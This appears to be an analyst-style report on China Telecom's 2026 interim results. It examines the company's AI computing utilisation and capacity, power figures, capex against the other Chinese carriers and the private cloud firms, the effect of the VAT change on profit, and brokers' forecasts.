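China Telecom's 2026 interim results give a utilisation rate of 94% for its intelligent computing, without defining the term. This almost certainly doesn't mean that the chips ran at 94% of their peak speed. The company's *Sustainability Report 2024* presents 47% as a leading result in China for training on 10,000 GPUs. That figure is "model FLOPs utilisation", the share of peak speed that goes into the calculations the model itself requires.

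The 94% is more likely the share of chips that customers have rented, or the share of time that chips have a job assigned. If 94% of the 70.8 EFLOPS were in use at 47% of peak speed, the useful speed would be about 31 EFLOPS. That estimate is high, because serving a finished model often uses less of a chip's peak speed than a well-tuned training run does.

As a rental rate, 94% is still high for a company that has just installed a third of its capacity. Even if all the older chips were in use, 83% of the new ones would also have to be in use to reach that rate. That is possible if customers had signed up in advance or if China Telecom uses many of the machines to train its own models. Revenue from intelligent computing rose by 95% in the half-year, while average self-owned capacity (the mean of the opening and closing figures) rose by about 50%. This is consistent with fuller use, although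 the revenue may include partners' capacity that China Telecom resells. The 94% rate may also apply only to the company's four largest clusters, which China Telecom mentions in the same sentence as the rate.

### The 10,000-GPU clusters

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. China Telecom reports four "heterogeneous" clusters, which mix types of chip, with 10,000 GPUs in each. If each chip performs 312 trillion operations per second, each cluster supplies 3.1 EFLOPS and the four together supply 12.5 EFLOPS, or 18% of self-owned capacity. Even if the chips were three times as fast, nearly half of the self-owned capacity would be outside these clusters.

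Much of the reported 70.8 EFLOPS total is probably in smaller installations. By the end of 2024 the company had pools of about 1,000 GPUs in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and it had reported pools for inference (running finished models) in 31 provinces. These are useful for serving nearby customers but not for training one very large model, which depends more on the size of the largest cluster than on total capacity.

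The company already had two liquid-cooled 10,000-GPU pools in 2024, one in the Beijing region and one in the Yangtze River Delta. China Telecom says a pool of that size at Lingang in Shanghai, which opened in March 2024, uses Chinese-made chips. The company does not say whether the four clusters of 2026 include the earlier pools, so some of the four may not be new.

### Two power figures that do not form a series

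At the end of 2025 China Telecom had more than 3.2 gigawatts (GW) of "rack power capacity". In mid-2026 it reported a "total power capacity" of nearly 8GW for its AI data centres. If both figures measured the same thing, it would have added about 4.8GW in six months, four times the combined size of the 20-odd high-power projects its chairman described in March.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Rack capacity is the electricity available to the equipment in the racks. A total for the site would also include cooling and losses in the power supply. In a modern data centre these usually add less than half, which would bring 3.2GW to under 5GW. The rest of the difference may be grid connections and sites that the company holds for later phases. China Telecom said in its 2025 results that it was building up reserves of server rooms and electricity at national computing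 hubs.

Neither figure measures AI computing. The company had more than 580,000 data-centre cabinets in mid-2025, so 3.2GW averages about 5.5 kilowatts per cabinet, which is ordinary for general-purpose servers. AI cabinets can draw far more, and in the first half of 2026 over half of the newly added power went to cabinets above 100 kilowatts. A standard Nvidia server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts. At that rate, 227,000 A100s would need about 184 megawatts, or 6% of the rack capacity at the end of 2025.

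## How to compare China Telecom with other carriers and private cloud firms

China Telecom plans to put 35% of its 2026 capex into computing, while China Mobile plans 28%. China Mobile will still spend about RMB12 billion more on computing, because its total budget is almost twice as large.

### The carriers' plans for 2026

Yicai Global reported the 2026 plans of China Mobile and China Unicom in March, and China Unicom (2026) also gives its plan in its annual results release. The China Telecom row uses guidance from the company's March briefing. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

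| 2026 plan | Total capex | Change from 2025 | Computing capex | Computing share | Computing capex against 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 136.6 | −9.5% | 37.8 | 28% | 3.6% |
| China Telecom | 73.0 | −9.2% | about 25.6 | 35% | 4.8% |
| China Unicom | about 50 | about −8% | over 17.5 | over 35% | over 4.5% |

China Telecom plans to spend the most on computing for its size of the three carriers. But it would have to spend 52% of its budget on computing to match China Mobile's planned computing spending in yuan.

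China Telecom's lead in the share of capex spent on computing depends partly on how carriers classify their spending. China Mobile lists RMB8.9 billion for "smart networks" separately. Adding that to its computing capex brings its share to 34%, almost the same as China Telecom's. The carriers have no common definition of computing capex, so a gap of a few percentage points between them means little.

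In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's capex rose 4.5% to RMB61 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China Mobile's First-Half Profit Falls 6.3%*. China Unicom (2026) reported capex of RMB24.1 billion in its August release, with 37% going to computing. It also said computing spending had risen by more than 80%, so that spending was at most about RMB5 billion a year earlier. The other two computing figures below assume that the full-year share also applied to the first half.

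| First half of 2026 | Capex, RMB billion | Share of the year's plan | Computing capex, RMB billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 61.0 | 45% | about 17 (assumed) |
| China Telecom | 32.4 | 44% | about 11.3 (assumed) |
| China Unicom | 24.1 | 48% | 8.9 |

To meet its plan, China Mobile needs to spend 18% less in the second half of 2026 than it did in the second half of 2025. It spent RMB58.4 billion in the first half of 2025 and about RMB92.5 billion in the second, and has RMB75.6 billion left for the second half of 2026.

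*运营商高股息底盘稳固 算力升级打开成长新空间* (中财网, 2026), a December digest of brokers' views, puts the three carriers' capex for the first nine months at RMB259.6 billion, down 9.1%. This secondary figure is best avoided, because it exactly matches the sum of their full-year plans, and they had spent only RMB117.5 billion by the end of June.

### China Mobile's categories change too

In March 2024, China Mobile planned to spend RMB47.5 billion on computing that year, 21.5% more than in 2023, out of total capital spending of RMB173 billion, according to the Guosen Securities (國信證券) note *China Mobile (600941): Net profit achieved good growth*. This implies that it spent about RMB39 billion on computing in 2023.

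The 2026 plan of RMB37.8 billion is supposed to be a 62.4% increase, which implies only about RMB23 billion in 2025. The figures for 2023 to 2026 are therefore RMB39 billion, 47.5 billion, 23 billion and 37.8 billion. Some of the fall in 2025 may be real, because total capex was shrinking and the 2024 figure was only a plan. But the company was adding AI capacity quickly, so it is hard to believe that its spending halved. More likely, the older category covered more kinds of spending, as China Telecom's "industrial digitalisation" did.

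The 62.4% figure shows growth only from 2025 to 2026. The 2026 plan is smaller in yuan than the 2024 plan.

### Similar EFLOPS, different ownership

The capacity figures that the carriers gave with their 2025 results look easy to rank.

| | EFLOPS | Number format | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | FP16 | Self-built and leased |
| China Telecom | 91 | Not stated | Self-owned (46 at the end of 2025) and accessed |
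| China Unicom | 45 | Not stated | Not stated |

China Mobile repeated its figure, with the FP16 label, in an April filing. A carrier pays for the machines it leases and normally controls them for the length of the contract. Accessed machines stay with a partner, who may have little spare time on them to sell. China Mobile's 92.5 EFLOPS therefore probably includes more computing under its own control than China Telecom's 91, but nobody can say how much more without knowing the size of the leased part.

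A rough estimate suggests that the leased part is large. China Mobile's 2024 plan was for a little over 17 EFLOPS of intelligent computing. At China Telecom's average cost of RMB0.82 billion per EFLOPS, the RMB23 billion that China Mobile spent in 2025 would have bought about 28 more, for a total of about 45. Leasing, cheaper chips or capacity above the 2024 plan would have to explain the rest, which is roughly half of the 92.5 EFLOPS.

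Together, the three totals also exceed the industry ministry's count. They add up to 228.5 EFLOPS, while the ministry says the same carriers could schedule 94.4 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. China Telecom's self-owned capacity and China Unicom's total already come to 91 EFLOPS, which would leave almost nothing for China Mobile. The ministry must be using a narrower definition than at least one of the companies. Double counting of partners' machines may add to the gap.

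### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies and publish their capital spending every quarter. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is unlisted, and its figures come from unnamed people quoted in the press.

李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*, reported that Tencent's capex for July to September 2026 was RMB81.4 billion, more than six times the figure a year earlier. The nine-month total was RMB166.2 billion, so the first half came to RMB84.7 billion.

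Alibaba's capital spending in the same quarter (July to September 2026) was RMB50.5 billion, up from RMB31.5 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives RMB67.8 billion for April to June. Alibaba's financial year starts in April, so its "second quarter" is the calendar third quarter, and a table that matches quarters by number could compare different periods.

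| RMB billion | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, all capex | 84.7 | 81.4 | Company |
| Alibaba, all capex | 67.8 (April–June only) | 50.5 | Company |
| ByteDance, all capex | – | – | Press: up to about 470 for the year |
| Three carriers, computing capex | about 37 | – | Company totals, partly assumed shares |
| China Telecom, computing capex | about 11.3 | – | Company total, assumed share |

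Unlike the carriers' computing capex, Tencent's capex includes land, offices and intellectual property as well as data centres and IT equipment, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Yet even if half of Tencent's first-half capex had nothing to do with computing, the rest would exceed the computing capex of all three carriers combined. Tencent's capex also excludes the large prepayments for AI computing that it made in the third quarter, which it counts under operating cash flow.

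Spending plans are harder to compare. Alibaba announced in 2025 that it would invest more than RMB380 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. That averages about RMB127 billion a year, five times China Telecom's planned computing capex for 2026. On 19 November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changes in computing policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term target, but he still expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reported that Tencent expects its cash capex to stay near the current peak through 2027.

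Reported figures for ByteDance's capital spending have grown over the year. In May, Feng (2026) cited unnamed sources in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. By September, according to 丁 (2026) in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, Bloomberg's sources said the company was discussing up to $70 billion for 2026, more than double the year before, and another report suggested spending could reach $100 billion in 2027. In November, 金融界's *字节跳动据报数周内推AI智能体 计划最高投入700亿美元* (2026) repeated the $70 billion figure, again from unnamed sources, but did not specify a year for it.

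The $70 billion ceiling under discussion is about RMB470 billion, nearly six times what the three carriers together plan to spend on computing in 2026. It belongs in a separate column from audited or even company-reported figures. ByteDance's $29.6 billion loan should also be kept separate from those figures. Headlines linked it to AI, but Bloomberg's sources said the money was mainly for general corporate purposes.

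Statements from Alibaba and Tencent also help explain why China Telecom's computing capex per EFLOPS fell so steeply in 2026. Alibaba gave rising prices for chip components as one reason for its higher capex. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, described equipment prices in 2026 and 2027 as high (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). Cheaper hardware is therefore a less likely explanation for the fall than a delay between China Telecom paying for machines and counting them in its reported capacity.

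### What China Telecom earns from the spending

Cash flow is the first point in China Telecom's favour. In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent had a free cash outflow of RMB69.1 billion and Alibaba one of RMB34.5 billion. China Telecom had an inflow of RMB28.9 billion in the first half, up 121%, which covered its interim dividend almost twice. Its capex was well below its depreciation and amortisation of RMB51.4 billion. If capex stays below depreciation, the depreciation charge should fall, although AI servers usually wear out faster than cables and ducts.

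Free cash flow rose by about RMB15.8 billion, but lower capex accounted for only RMB1.8 billion of that. The other RMB14 billion came from operating cash flow, which had been unusually weak a year earlier. By September the rise in operating cash flow had narrowed to 11.9%, according to 杨 (2026), in *中国电信：2026年第三季度净利润66.2亿元*. The nine-month figures imply that third-quarter operating cash flow was roughly 9% lower than a year before, so some of the first-half gain was probably due to timing.

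China Telecom's best growth figure is the 95% rise in intelligent computing revenue in the first half. The company did not disclose the amount, but it can't be very large. Intelligent computing is part of the Intelligence Business, whose total revenue grew by about RMB2.1 billion. Unless other parts of that business shrank, intelligent computing added no more than that, so its half-year revenue would be RMB4.2 billion or less.

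China Telecom's wider "intelligent revenues" category brought in RMB12.3 billion in 2025, or 2.3% of total revenue. The company invested RMB20.2 billion in computing infrastructure that year, but one year's revenue need not cover that investment, because it will last several years and some of the computing serves the company itself. By comparison, Alibaba's AI products brought in RMB17.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than China Telecom's category did in all of 2025.

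Cloud growth is the weakest part of China Telecom's case. Tianyi Cloud's revenue grew 17.2% in 2024, 6.0% in 2025 and 7.8% in the first half of 2026, when it reached RMB61.8 billion. Alibaba's cloud and AI computing business had revenue of RMB61.0 billion in a single quarter, up 53%, and Tencent's cloud revenue grew 35%.

China Telecom also trails the other carriers, but by a smaller gap. Its data-centre revenue rose 9.3% in the first half, compared with 11% at China Unicom and 13.2% at China Mobile. The China Mobile figure comes from CLS's *A-Share Leading Companies Set to Pay Over RMB 50 Billion in Dividends* (2026). Data-centre revenue is the safest line to compare because the definitions of other lines can change. China Unicom's "computing power revenue" went from 15.4% of service revenue in its March release to 23.6% in August, mostly because the company added smart applications and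 cloud-AI services to the definition.

### How much of the profit fall is tax

China Telecom's profit fell 14.9% in the first half of 2026, to RMB19.6 billion. The company says it grew on a comparable basis, excluding that year's change in value-added tax (VAT). On 1 January, the VAT rate on mobile data, text messages and broadband access rose from 6% to 9%.

If retail prices stay the same, the carrier absorbs the difference, keeping RMB100 of every RMB109 a customer pays instead of RMB102.8. Revenue from the affected services falls by 2.75% with no change in demand, and since costs stay much the same, nearly all of the lost revenue comes out of profit.

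China Telecom doesn't state how much of the fall in its profit came from VAT, but its claim can be tested. Profit fell by RMB3.4 billion after tax, or about RMB4.5 billion before it. For VAT to account for all of that, the affected services must have brought in about RMB165 billion in the first half of 2025. Mobile and fixed-line services together brought in RMB170.7 billion, but that includes voice calls, which are not on the list of affected services. Dedicated internet lines for businesses, which China Telecom counts elsewhere, may make up some of the difference.

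VAT therefore probably explains most of the fall in profit, and could just about explain all of it. The comparable figure was also raised by investment income and the share of associates' profits, which rose by RMB1.5 billion, while operating profit fell 19.5%.

Revenue from industrial digitalisation, the business services that are supposed to benefit from AI, fell 6.6% (The Standard, 2026). Even if the higher VAT rate applied to every service in that category, it would explain only 2.75 percentage points of the fall. The remaining 4 points or so could reflect weak demand, lower prices or contracts that the company chose to drop, but the interim results do not show which.

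The other carriers' results support a common cause for the fall in profits. Profits fell at all three carriers over the first nine months while cash flow rose, according to 财新网's *三大运营商三季报净利下降 现金流逆势增长* (2026). However, China Unicom's 34.6% drop in the first half was partly due to the timing of staff costs. China Mobile's nine-month net profit fell only 7.9%, but its operating profit fell 14.3%, according to 李 (2026) in *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%*. Income from its large financial holdings reduced the fall in net profit.

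The tax change will stop distorting growth rates in 2027, but the carriers will still pay the extra tax in cash every year. 中财网's digest calls the change a one-off accounting disturbance, which is fair only for the growth rates.

### How analysts judged it

According to GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley*, China Telecom's profit for the last quarter of 2025 was 36% below Morgan Stanley's estimate, mainly because of weak revenue. The bank kept its neutral rating on the stock in March 2026, with a target price of HK$5.5.

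Chinese brokers stayed positive on China Telecom after its first-quarter profit fell 17%, though most cut their forecasts. In *26Q1 业绩承压，智能收入增速保持较高增速*, a note from Everbright Securities, 付 (2026) bases this positive view on falling capex, better free cash flow and rising dividends, but accepts that the older businesses are near their peak while the new ones still need investment. In *中国电信 26Q1业绩点评*, 于 and 温 (2026) of Changjiang Securities attribute the fall in profit mainly to VAT and expect it to narrow over the year. Their cash-flow table puts 2026 capital spending at RMB94.5 billion, far above the company's guidance of RMB73 billion, so the table is a poor guide to free cash flow.

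The Huatai Securities team including Gao and Tang blames both VAT and slower growth in the traditional business. *AI 时代数智化收入增速有望提升* (王, 王 and colleagues, 2026) compares China Telecom with telecom companies such as Verizon, Orange and China Mobile rather than with Alibaba or Tencent. The telecom companies trade at an average of 1.5 times book value (net assets per share). Huatai values China Telecom's Shanghai shares at 1.6 times because of its cloud prospects in AI, yet it forecasts that cloud growth will slow to 4.0% in 2026 and 3.5% in 2028. Growth in the first half was faster than those forecasts, but the premium is hard to justify from the forecasts themselves.

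| Broker | Date (2026) | Rating | Profit forecast for 2026, RMB billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everbright | 24 April | Buy | 31.3 |
| Huatai | 26 April | Buy | 28.0 |
| TF Securities | 26 April | Overweight | 28.1 |
| Changjiang | 27 April | Buy | 29.4 |

Profit for the first nine months was RMB26.2 billion. If fourth-quarter profit matches the RMB2.4 billion from the same quarter of 2025, full-year profit will be about RMB28.6 billion, between the forecasts of TF Securities and Changjiang. Reaching Everbright's forecast would require twice that fourth-quarter profit.

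By October, Citi thought share prices already reflected the slower growth. It kept "buy" ratings on the Hong Kong shares of all three carriers, whose dividend yields averaged about 7%, and said attention was moving to dividends and to what the carriers could earn from AI infrastructure, according to 中金在线's *花旗：中资电讯股第三季增长放缓已反映 维持三大运营商H股“买入”评级* (2026). The two are connected for China Telecom because it already pays out 75% of profit, so unless it raises that ratio again, its dividend can grow only if profit does. Its interim dividend for 2026 was 11.4% lower than the year before.
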